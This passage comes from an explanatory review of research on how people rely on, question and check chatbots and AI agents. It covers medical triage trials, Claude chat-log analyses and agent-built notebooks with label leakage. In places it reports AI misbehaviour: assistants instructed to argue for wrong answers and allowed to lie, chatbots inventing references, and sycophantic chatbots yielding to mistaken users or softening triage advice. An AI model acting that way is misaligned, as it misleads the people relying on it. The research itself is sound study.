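The second experiment limited half of its 485 participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. Unaided accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Hurried people were not noticeably more willing to follow the chatbot. They followed 72% of its wrong answers, compared with 75% without time pressure. Time pressure lowered regular users' accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right, and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. Correct advice from a chatbot can therefore make up for lack of time, since hurried regular users who received it did about twice as well as hurried people who rarely consulted the chatbot.

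In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid about half of 450 participants 20 cents for each right answer, with an entry into a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%. These rates correspond to a d′, a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, of about 1.2 instead of 0.3, so the group was much more discerning and not just more suspicious.

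They also became better at the puzzles themselves. Unaided accuracy was 64% with payment and feedback and 42% without. Like the experts in the imaging studies, they may have rejected more wrong advice because they had a better answer of their own. Compared with working unaided, wrong advice still lowered accuracy by 19 points in the paid group and 12 points in the other group, though the difference between these drops could be due to chance. The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

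### Giving up on "I don't know"

People can also protect themselves by declining to answer when they don't know enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. These details rarely appear in writing, so the language model giving the advice almost always made up a wrong answer.

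In the first two experiments, participants could ask for advice and had no money at stake. In the next three, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do above search results. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer.

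| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2%. The AI therefore replaced answers that would have been right, as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. In the third experiment, the share of wrong answers rose from 40% to 87%.

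In the second experiment, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it. When money was at stake, the averages were 38 and 74. The abstract describes this as nearly doubling, which fits the groups with money at stake but understates the rise in the others.

People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice less often and got more answers right, although they still rarely declined to answer. Under the third experiment's payment rule, average losses over the six questions work out to about 3 cents for people without AI and about 36 cents for people with AI, though anyone could have avoided a loss by leaving every question blank.

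Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result can't reflect sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. People whose chatbot has usually been right have a reason to answer questions they would otherwise have declined, and the experiments don't show what happens when the advice is usually good. The wrong answers came from a fairly weak model, Step 3.5 Flash. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. The experiments are better evidence of how people respond to a confident answer than of how often chatbots mislead them.

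### Do people learn that an assistant is unreliable?

Jones and colleagues tested whether people stop trusting a source that repeatedly gives them wrong answers. Working alone, participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Some experiments also included an assistant that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant.

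In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one that participants had been unsure about. In the third, it was one they had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant argued against that answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback. The table shows the share who switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

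| Fifth question | Feedback | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned to be wary when they got feedback. When they didn't, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. The figures for unsure participants need some discounting, because people with little confidence in their own answer might have switched about 40% of the time anyway.

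People without feedback noticed some of the errors. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer they had rejected, and 48% when it argued for a false one. But those who had resisted a false claim did not become more sceptical on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

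Participants also had high trust in the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, which compared GPT-5 with human advisers, people switched their answers 83% of the time for the AI and 50% for the human on the first question where the adviser disagreed. Explanations seem to matter a lot. In the third experiment, 42% of participants changed their minds on the final question when the assistant could argue for its wrong answer, compared with 17% when it only stated the same answer.

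Confidence helped protect people who were right from being persuaded by the AI. Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident, but 60% of those who were 90% confident. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so keeping any answer they were that confident in would have preserved nearly as many mistakes as correct answers.

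Need for cognition protected people here too, with each additional standard deviation lowering the assistant's success rate by 3.9 percentage points. People's ratings of their own expertise in physics, logic and probability predicted slightly better answers before the conversation, but did not predict resistance. Most participants were undergraduates and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this doesn't contradict the results for radiologists.

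These assistants were more aggressive than an ordinary chatbot because they were instructed to persuade and allowed to lie. The participants had no financial stake in their answers and had only five short conversations, much less experience than a regular user has. Even so, the experiments make it doubtful that familiarity with a chatbot is enough to teach people to recognize when it is wrong.

### Do people know how well they check?

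People who overestimate their accuracy have little reason to check more. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge their own performance, using 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test. The research was led by Aalto University in Finland and appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* in February 2026, according to Live Science's *The more that people use AI*.

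In the first of two studies, 246 people solved the problems with ChatGPT and had to send it at least one message per problem. They got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 for an earlier sample without AI and 13.7 for ChatGPT alone. On average, they thought they had got 16.5 right. The researchers classified 59% as relying heavily on the chatbot, typically by pasting in the problem and taking its answer, and 22% as using it to check answers they had worked out themselves.

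Participants had only a weak sense of which of their answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. Given a right and a wrong answer from the same person, confidence would be higher for the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Similarly, in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, higher confidence went with a better chance of being right, but people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

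Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* attributes the overestimation to AI, but the second study gives reason to doubt this. It had its own comparison group without AI and promised a bonus for accurate self-assessment. People with ChatGPT scored 13.3 out of 20 and guessed 17.1, while people without it scored 9.7 and guessed 13.6, so the two groups overestimated by 3.8 and 3.9 points. In this test, using ChatGPT raised actual and estimated scores by about the same amount and did not visibly widen the gap between them. The comparison is not quite even, because people who score 13 have less room to overestimate than people who score 10.

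Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants in the first study to rate their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on appraising AI critically and using it in practice, were not reliably related to overestimation, and none of the three predicted how many problems people solved. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the university's statement that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which is too strong a claim for such a small correlation. The correlation may only mean that people who rate themselves highly in one area also do so in others.

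The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, the questionnaire from Lau and colleagues mentioned earlier, asks about habits more than technical knowledge. It has three parts:

- verification, which covers checking the source and content of AI output;
- motivation, which covers wanting to learn how the models work and where they fail;
- reflection, which covers thinking about the wider consequences of relying on AI.

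High scores predicted more checking, more accurate judgements of a chatbot's claims and deeper reflection about responsible use of AI. Lau and colleagues also found that a person's scores were fairly stable over time, and that people who were more open to experience, more extraverted or more cheerful tended to score higher, as did people who used AI more often. High scorers therefore seem to be engaged users who check what AI tells them. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, by contrast, people with a higher need for cognition tended to use the chatbot less.

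A self-rating can still be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills and self-monitoring predicted neither how they managed their use of a chatbot in a science task nor how well they did. Lau and colleagues have stronger evidence because they compared questionnaire scores with performance on a fact-checking task. An employer who wants to know whether staff catch AI errors would still learn more by planting some errors and counting how many the staff catch.

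### Do these habits cause better checking?

Shaw and Nave randomised whether the chatbot was right, so their experiment shows that its wrong answers lowered people's accuracy. They could not randomise need for cognition or intelligence, and people who differ in these traits differ in other ways too.

Skill at tests is one rival explanation. People with high fluid intelligence tend to be good at this kind of puzzle, so they may correct the chatbot because they can solve the puzzle rather than because they habitually doubt the chatbot's answers. Education is another, since it may give people a taste for hard thinking and practice at exam questions. Shaw and Nave report no analysis that accounts for education. The traits they measured were only weakly correlated in the first experiment (between −0.19 and 0.18), so need for cognition and intelligence are at least not the same trait.

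The timing of the questionnaires is a particular problem for trust, because participants rated their trust in AI after the puzzles, when they had already decided how much to use the chatbot. Someone who had relied on it for seven puzzles might report more trust in order to be consistent, and someone who had caught it in an error might report less. The large effect of trust could therefore partly reflect the effect of chatbot use on trust. Jones and colleagues also measured need for cognition at the end, but five short conversations seem less likely to change how much a person enjoys thinking.

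Researchers could remove some of these doubts by measuring the traits weeks beforehand, along with education and unaided skill at similar puzzles. They could test the habit directly by asking a randomly chosen half of the participants to try out each answer before accepting it, as in the sourdough example.

The best causal evidence so far comes from experiments that changed people's circumstances. In Shaw and Nave's study, randomly assigned payment and feedback doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback reduced how often a consistently wrong assistant misled people from 48% to 21%, a drop about seven times as large as the difference associated with one standard deviation of need for cognition. So people who usually accept a chatbot's errors can reject many more of them when they have a reason to think carefully and can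 see whether they were right. Everyday use seldom provides both. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or dietary advice may arrive late and have several possible causes, and that some questions never get a definite answer.

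## How well do people question and correct a chatbot?

Most of the experiments described so far fixed both the question and the AI's answer in advance. In an ordinary conversation, the user shapes the answer by choosing what to ask, which details to give, and when to object, rephrase or stop. People object to chatbots quite often, but they also leave out details the chatbot needs and pass over its good suggestions. Whether they check an answer seems to depend more on their habits than on whether the answer is wrong.

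### Information lost between user and chatbot

The clearest evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine*. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

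Some participants had to use one of three language models. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
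| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. Chatbots made no reliable difference to what people decided to do. Across all the groups, 43% chose the right course of action, while the models alone chose it 56.3% of the time.

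An AI's accuracy depends partly on the person asking. In the trial, the models were on average about 26 percentage points less likely to mention a relevant condition when they had to rely on what a person told them. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

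Two other participants were given the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other that they might have a migraine and should rest in a dark, quiet room, advice that could have killed a real patient, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of such a bleed. People without medical training can't be expected to know that, but a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

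People also left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had mentioned. Models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of people put one in their final answer. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any listed condition was on the doctors' list. People who listed every condition the chatbot mentioned would therefore have been correct about 69% of the time. On average, people listed only 1.33 conditions, while the chatbots mentioned 2.21.

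People chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random, and short answers don't explain why. Of the conditions the chatbots mentioned, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those that people listed. Some participants seem to have judged the suggestions by how the chatbot presented them, and one explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

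The participants were imagining their symptoms, so real patients might do better or worse than the trial suggests. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts and has a strong reason to keep asking questions, but may also be too frightened or unwell to describe the symptoms clearly.

### Do newer models solve the problem?

The participants used their chatbots between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how much of the loss remains.

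Tests of models without users give mixed results on whether newer models do better. On *MedMT-Bench* (2026), a test of long medical conversations, GPT-5 scored 59.75% and GPT-4o 31.5%, so newer models should lose less of what a patient has told them. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models ten times on each of 45 written cases. The models had to classify each case as needing emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. The most accurate was o1-mini, at 74%, and newer models showed no overall improvement.

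Tests with simulated patients are a poor guide to how people will do. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4o playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the participants had. The simulated patients also found different scenarios easy than people did.

A chatbot that asks for missing details could prevent some of the loss. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran four studies with 163 people and built a chatbot that does this. In a blinded comparison, participants rated it more helpful, relevant and tailored to their concerns than an ordinary chatbot. They valued its questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns.

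Those ratings don't show that people ended up better informed. In a very small study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated medical answers from three chatbots. The doctors' ratings clearly separated better chatbots from worse ones, but the laypeople rated all three favourably. Asking more questions would also do little to help users who receive a relevant suggestion but don't use it. A chatbot that made fewer wrong suggestions might help them more.

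### How often do people question an answer?

In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), only 12 of the 63 survey respondents who had used chatbots for health information said they cross-checked it, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. Thirty of the 63 followed the chatbot's advice, which was also a lower rate than for the other sources. Some may have seen no need to check advice they weren't going to act on.

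Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude chatbot, based its *AI Fluency Index* on 9,830 conversations from one week in January, each with several exchanges. A Claude model checked them for 11 behaviours that the company considers signs of skilled use, such as clarifying a goal, checking a fact or asking the chatbot to explain its reasoning.

In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier answers instead of accepting the first one. These users were 5.6 times as likely as the others to question Claude's reasoning and 4 times as likely to point out missing context. Anthropic therefore advises people to continue the conversation and challenge anything that seems wrong.

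The advice is sensible, but the figures don't show that iterating makes people more critical. Users can only question an answer within a chat by sending another message about it, and sending such messages is most of what iterating means. Longer conversations also give people more chances to object. Users who iterated may also have had harder tasks or cared more about the result.

About an eighth of the conversations produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

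A polished result may discourage doubt, but users may also have checked it elsewhere. They could run a program or show a report to a colleague, and neither check would appear in the chat. Accuracy may also matter less for some artifacts, such as the layout of an app. Anthropic gives all three explanations but has no data to choose between them, so the finding is weak evidence that people scrutinise finished work less.

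### Friction and recovery

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger sample of 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford University researchers defined the categories, and Anthropic ran the analysis so that nobody outside the company saw individual chats.

People put more effort into tasks with higher stakes. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial, private tasks and 12.4 for tasks with severe or irreversible consequences, such as drafting contracts. The share of users who took the output unchanged was 21% for the trivial tasks and 13% for the high-stakes ones.

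From the second-highest level of stakes to the highest, the share of users who mainly reworked the output fell from 60% to 52%, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues describe this rise as close scrutiny in one part of their paper and as a possible weakening of oversight in another. Either could be right, since people ask for explanations both when they are checking an answer and when they can't judge it themselves.

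Friction, which the researchers define as anything that slows or blocks the user's progress, occurred in 49.7% of conversations. The user alone caused 19.4% of these cases, nearly always by giving too little information. The model alone caused 38.6%, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted, and made-up content accounted for 8.3%. In the remaining 42.0%, problems from the user and the model compounded, typically when a vague request led the model to misread what the user meant. The Oxford conversations often went wrong in the same way.

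Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction. In about half of these conversations, they made a direct repair, such as correcting the model or supplying missing material, and in 22.3% they reworded the request. The analysis classed friction as productive if it led to clarification, refinement or learning.

| What the user did | Productive outcome |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
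| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Any clarifying question or similar probe | 67.1% |
| Any direct repair | 61.8% |

Rewording a request without changing its substance worked less well, and was unproductive in 19.8% of cases. Rewording usually gives the model no new information, unlike an objection that includes a reason, such as "that can't be right, because the contract ends in March".

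The table doesn't show that challenging a chatbot makes its answers more accurate, because a language model labeled which outcomes were productive and had no independent way to tell whether the final answer was right. The researchers first compared a model's labels with their own on ten conversations per category from WildChat, a separate collection of chats, and the labels agreed 56% of the time. They then adjusted the instructions until the labels matched on those same chats, so the match is weak evidence of how accurate the labels were on the Claude conversations.

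People who can correct a factual error already know the fact, so their success may come from domain expertise more than from speaking up. If a user believes a false answer and leaves satisfied, the analysis would probably record no friction. The 78.7% therefore does not measure how often people catch errors. It also includes people who actively pressed the model to drop a refusal, for example by claiming urgency or authority, but did little to scrutinize its output.

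### What happens when researchers try to verify

Chat logs can't show why people skip a check or what they do in other windows. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers, from doctoral students to postdoctoral researchers, think aloud while using chatbots for their own work. The participants didn't know at first that the study was about verification.

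They all cared about accuracy in principle, but they weighed the effort of each check against its value. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that they might never need it. Six noticed inaccuracies and let them pass, sometimes reasonably. For example, one saw that the chatbot had named the wrong version of an AI model in a paper, decided that this didn't matter for the task, and went on to check a claim about the paper's data that did.

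Knowing the topic helped people notice errors. A participant who knew a paper's list of items saw that the chatbot had merged two of them and went back to the source. Participants new to a topic often didn't check at all. People could also stop checking early after a successful check. One person looked up a quotation, found it was genuine, and left three others unchecked.

The chatbots made verification harder by creating what Visani Scozzi and colleagues call an "illusion of relevance". A reply would open by paraphrasing the user's request and then list sources with fitting titles, though some of the sources didn't support the claims. One participant asked for papers on storytelling in health design. When the results seemed wrong, they suspected their own wording and reread the whole conversation. They found that the first reply had mentioned storytelling but suggested no papers about it.

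Asking the chatbot for better evidence didn't always work either. A participant working on a new research topic asked three times for sources and received invented, neatly formatted academic references, along with the same two partly relevant links. Checks outside the chat were more dependable. One participant looked up references in Google Scholar, and another ran a formula in a programming tool because they didn't trust ChatGPT's arithmetic. Most participants used GPT-4o or similar tools. Current chatbots may invent fewer references, but a real reference may still not support the claim.

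### Who checks, and does a friendly tone matter?

Some people check everything a chatbot tells them and others check nothing, even when a web search is one click away. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 offered an answer to each question, and half were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button for a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

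Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open them. Participants were somewhat more likely to do so when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but not detectably more likely when its answer was wrong. As in the experiments by Shaw and Nave, participants rated their trust after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had just done.

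Consulting other AI tools was associated with slightly higher accuracy, but visiting more ordinary websites was not. This is a poor reason to give up on web searches, because Yazan and colleagues picked the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm them. A second chatbot can also repeat the first one's mistake if both rely on the same pages.

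The experiment also tested tone. For about half of the participants, the chatbot began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The others got the same information in a neutral style. The warm tone had no significant effect on whether people opened other sources, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with wrong answers.

Yazan and colleagues found that a warm tone multiplied people's odds of agreeing with a chatbot's wrong answers by 2.1 and with its right answers by 1.9, although both effects were close to the threshold for statistical significance and only the first reached it. They conclude that warmth increases overreliance, but it seems to have made people more willing to accept advice in general, without changing their ability to tell good advice from bad. Warmth also didn't significantly lower people's accuracy on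 the questions that the chatbot got wrong, perhaps because those who rejected its answer often picked another wrong option. A warm tone is therefore a plausible risk, but this experiment doesn't show that it leads to more mistakes.

### When the chatbot gives way

Objecting to a chatbot's answers is a good way to check them only if the user tends to object to the ones that are wrong, because a chatbot may give in to a user who is mistaken. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. Sycophancy makes objecting different from searching the web or running a test, where the results don't depend on what the user hopes to find.

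In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that advises people how urgently to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when a written case mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. This shows that a mistaken opinion in the user's message can change the advice. It isn't direct evidence of how the service responds to an objection, because the cases involved no real users and included the reassurance from the start.

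A chatbot that changes its answer whenever a user objects can leave the user with more errors, even if the user has some ability to spot them. In an invented example, a chatbot is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a user objects to 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. Because right answers are more common, 24 of the 36 objections are mistaken. If the chatbot changes its answer after every objection and the user accepts the new answer, 12 errors are corrected and 24 are created, so the score falls from 80 to 68. If it changes its answer only when the objection is correct, the score rises to 92.

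The user behaves the same way in both cases, but the first might look more productive in a chat log because every objection leads to a revised answer. Counting objections therefore can't show who checks well without a record of which answers were right.

Users can learn more from challenging a chatbot if they do not reveal which answer they expect. They can ask what evidence would count against a claim, or compare the answer with information they have withheld. One participant in the Oxford trial withheld some details of the scenario and later used them to test whether the conditions the chatbot had suggested were correct.

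## Who stays in charge when an AI agent does the work?

An AI agent carries out a task of many steps itself, whereas a chatbot gives an answer that its user still has to act on. For example, an agent asked for a sales forecast might find and clean the data, choose a method, write and run the code, and return a report with charts. If it dropped half the customers while cleaning the data, the charts would look just as neat, and the mistake would be in a step that nobody looked at.

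People can therefore produce work that they couldn't have done themselves and may not be able to check. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used a coding agent to build a working healthcare platform. The doctors in the imaging experiments could compare the AI's suggestion with the scan, but someone who receives a finished report has nothing to compare it with unless they go back to the data.

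### The missing column

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company work with an agent while thinking aloud. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. All used GitHub Copilot, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists, which gave candidates several days to do it without AI.

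The data included time spent in meetings and on email, but not who had left. The instructions told participants to construct or simulate the missing column. In the researchers' trial runs, an agent given only the instructions invented a rule for who had left, then built a model that predicted the result from the same columns the rule had used. This mistake is a form of label leakage, where the "label" is the outcome a model has to predict.

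Suppose the agent decides that employees have "left" if they work more than 10 evening hours a week and spend less than one hour with their manager.

| Employee | Evening hours | Hours with manager | "Left" under the agent's rule | Really left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.5 | Yes | Unknown |
| B | 11 | 2 | No | Unknown |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | No | Unknown |
| D | 14 | 0 | Yes | Unknown |

A model that predicts the "left" column from the two columns of hours will only learn the rule. It will score close to 100%, even on employees the agent held back for testing, because the same rule determined their "left" values too. In the trial runs, the reported accuracy of such models was about 90% or more.

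Suppose that 10 of 100 employees left and that the agent's rule has no connection with leaving. If the rule marks 20 people, about 2 of them will be leavers. The model's predictions match the rule for all 100 employees, so its measured accuracy is 100%. But it wrongly flags about 18 people and misses about 8 leavers, so its true accuracy is about 74%, lower than the 90% from predicting that nobody leaves.

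No accuracy figure from these data could show whether the company can predict departures. A sound notebook (a document that combines code, results and text) would include this limitation and present the model as a demonstration.

### Finishing and understanding

Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on participants' own ratings of their data-science experience and confidence. The experts were the five data scientists, two product managers and a software engineer. The researchers scored each notebook for completeness (whether it had the required parts) and validity (whether it avoided mistakes such as leakage). They also tested whether participants could explain what they had built.

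| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Code ran fully and gave example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which columns the model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Noticed the circularity | 2 people | Nobody |
| Models with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Novices' notebooks were about 15 percentage points more complete on average, but experts understood far more of what they had made. Expertise made much less difference to the notebooks' quality than to understanding. Leakage was almost as common in the experts' models as in the novices', and none of the 11 people with leakage in their models noticed it. Two novices had models without leakage, but neither had recognised the problem, so their sound notebooks did not show that they could have caught it.

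Both people who noticed the circularity were data scientists. One understood everything the researchers asked about but completed only 12.5% of the notebook. The notebooks of the seven participants with the highest understanding were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whom the researchers could score.

Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. The experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. One data scientist split the task among three subagents (agents working under the main one) and looked at none of their intermediate reasoning. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said. He also ran out of time before reading the result, so his training could not help him check the work.

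Participants who reported more trust in AI before the task were more confident in their output afterwards (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the AI, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Expertise may explain some of their confidence, because participants with more expertise also tended to trust AI more (a correlation of 0.51).

Distrust did not help people who lacked the knowledge to act on it. The least trusting participant, a designer, felt uncomfortable asking the agent to do things she didn't know how to do, but saw no alternative. Her notebook was 63% complete, and she gave herself the lowest possible ratings for success, confidence and understanding.

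### Who made the decisions

Experts and novices differed most in how they worked. Ma and colleagues labelled what each person did when planning, building and reviewing. The building and reviewing rows leave out one novice, who refused to let the agent build anything.

| Stage | What people did | Experts | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Pasted in the instructions | 3 of 9 | 82% | 51% |
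| Planning | Asked the agent questions | 1 of 6 | 38% | 50% |
| Planning | Explored the data and split up the task | 4 of 5 | 18% | 65% |
| Building | Left it to the agent | 3 of 13 | 68% | 52% |
| Building | Steered the method | 5 of 6 | 27% | 62% |
| Reviewing | Skimmed the result | 3 of 9 | 79% | 52% |
| Reviewing | Asked the agent questions | 1 of 6 | 46% | 53% |
| Reviewing | Criticised and redirected the work | 4 of 4 | 16% | 62% |

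A typical hands-on expert charted the data before deciding what the agent should do. They then gave the agent one piece of the work at a time, chose the method themselves and questioned the results. One data scientist started with a simple model he could follow, and planned to give the agent more freedom later.

At the other extreme, one designer sent only two prompts. He first gave the agent the full instructions and requested a plan, then listed the required outputs and asked whether the prototype included them all. His notebook was 100% complete, but he could not answer any of the questions about it. Asking the agent whether the outputs were present did not test whether the model made sense. Another novice had agents criticise each other's work and also produced a complete notebook with undetected leakage.

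Ma and colleagues summarize the contrast as "experts decide, novices approve". This fits about half of the experts well, but three others pasted in the instructions, let the agent do the building and skimmed the result, as many novices did. People's level of participation correlated strongly with their understanding (0.73), so an expert who only approves can end up in much the same position as a novice.

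Novices found it harder to take part usefully, even when they tried. One designer read most of the agent's output aloud and still scored zero on understanding. Another said she "cannot really pick out issues" but would keep reading. A third spent the session asking about statistical concepts, built almost nothing, and couldn't recall the details afterwards.

Novices also overestimated how involved they would be. Before the session, participants rated on a five-point scale how much control they normally keep when they work with AI. Seven of the 12 novices kept less control than they had claimed, and none kept more. Experts' ratings were about right on average. The gap between novices' ratings and their behavior may be partly due to the unfamiliar task, since the ratings were about their usual work.

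The same doubt applies to other studies that ask people what they would do. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) asked 56 engineering students how they would use an AI on a future task similar to one they had just seen. They chose to use the AI and check its output 59% of the time, and to hand over the task completely 12% of the time. The study did not test whether they would actually check.

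Some errors escaped everyone, with or without an agent. In a separate exercise, Ma's participants reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. The text openly stated that it left out employees who didn't use a certain tool, and 70% of participants noticed that this was wrong. Nobody noticed that the text interpreted a negative correlation when the results showed correlations close to zero. Finding that error required comparing the claim with the numbers behind it.

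### Does the agent cause the loss of understanding?

Ma and colleagues offer their results as hypotheses for larger studies. All 20 participants worked for one company and rated their own expertise. The 30-minute limit also put careful workers at a disadvantage. Someone who spends 20 minutes exploring the data can hardly finish in time, but might produce the best notebook given several days. Participants also chose how to work, so those who already knew the subject may have been both more involved and better able to answer the questions.

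Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, removed that last problem by assigning tools at random. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered questions about their own program.

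The agent users built more accurate programs, but their understanding of those programs was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. Among agent users, students with weaker programming skills produced code as accurate as that of stronger students but understood it less well. An employer or teacher who looked only at the finished programs would have missed the difference in understanding.

The students then had to extend their programs with only the limited chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but they had started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for the quality of the starting code, the agent users did worse.

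Agent users who accepted edits one file at a time got 78% of the questions right, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits automatically. The first group already had stronger programming skills, and even they understood their code less well than the average chatbot user. Approving each change seems to be a poor substitute for writing some of the code. Most students preferred the agent, although they recognised that they understood less.

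### When people stop checking

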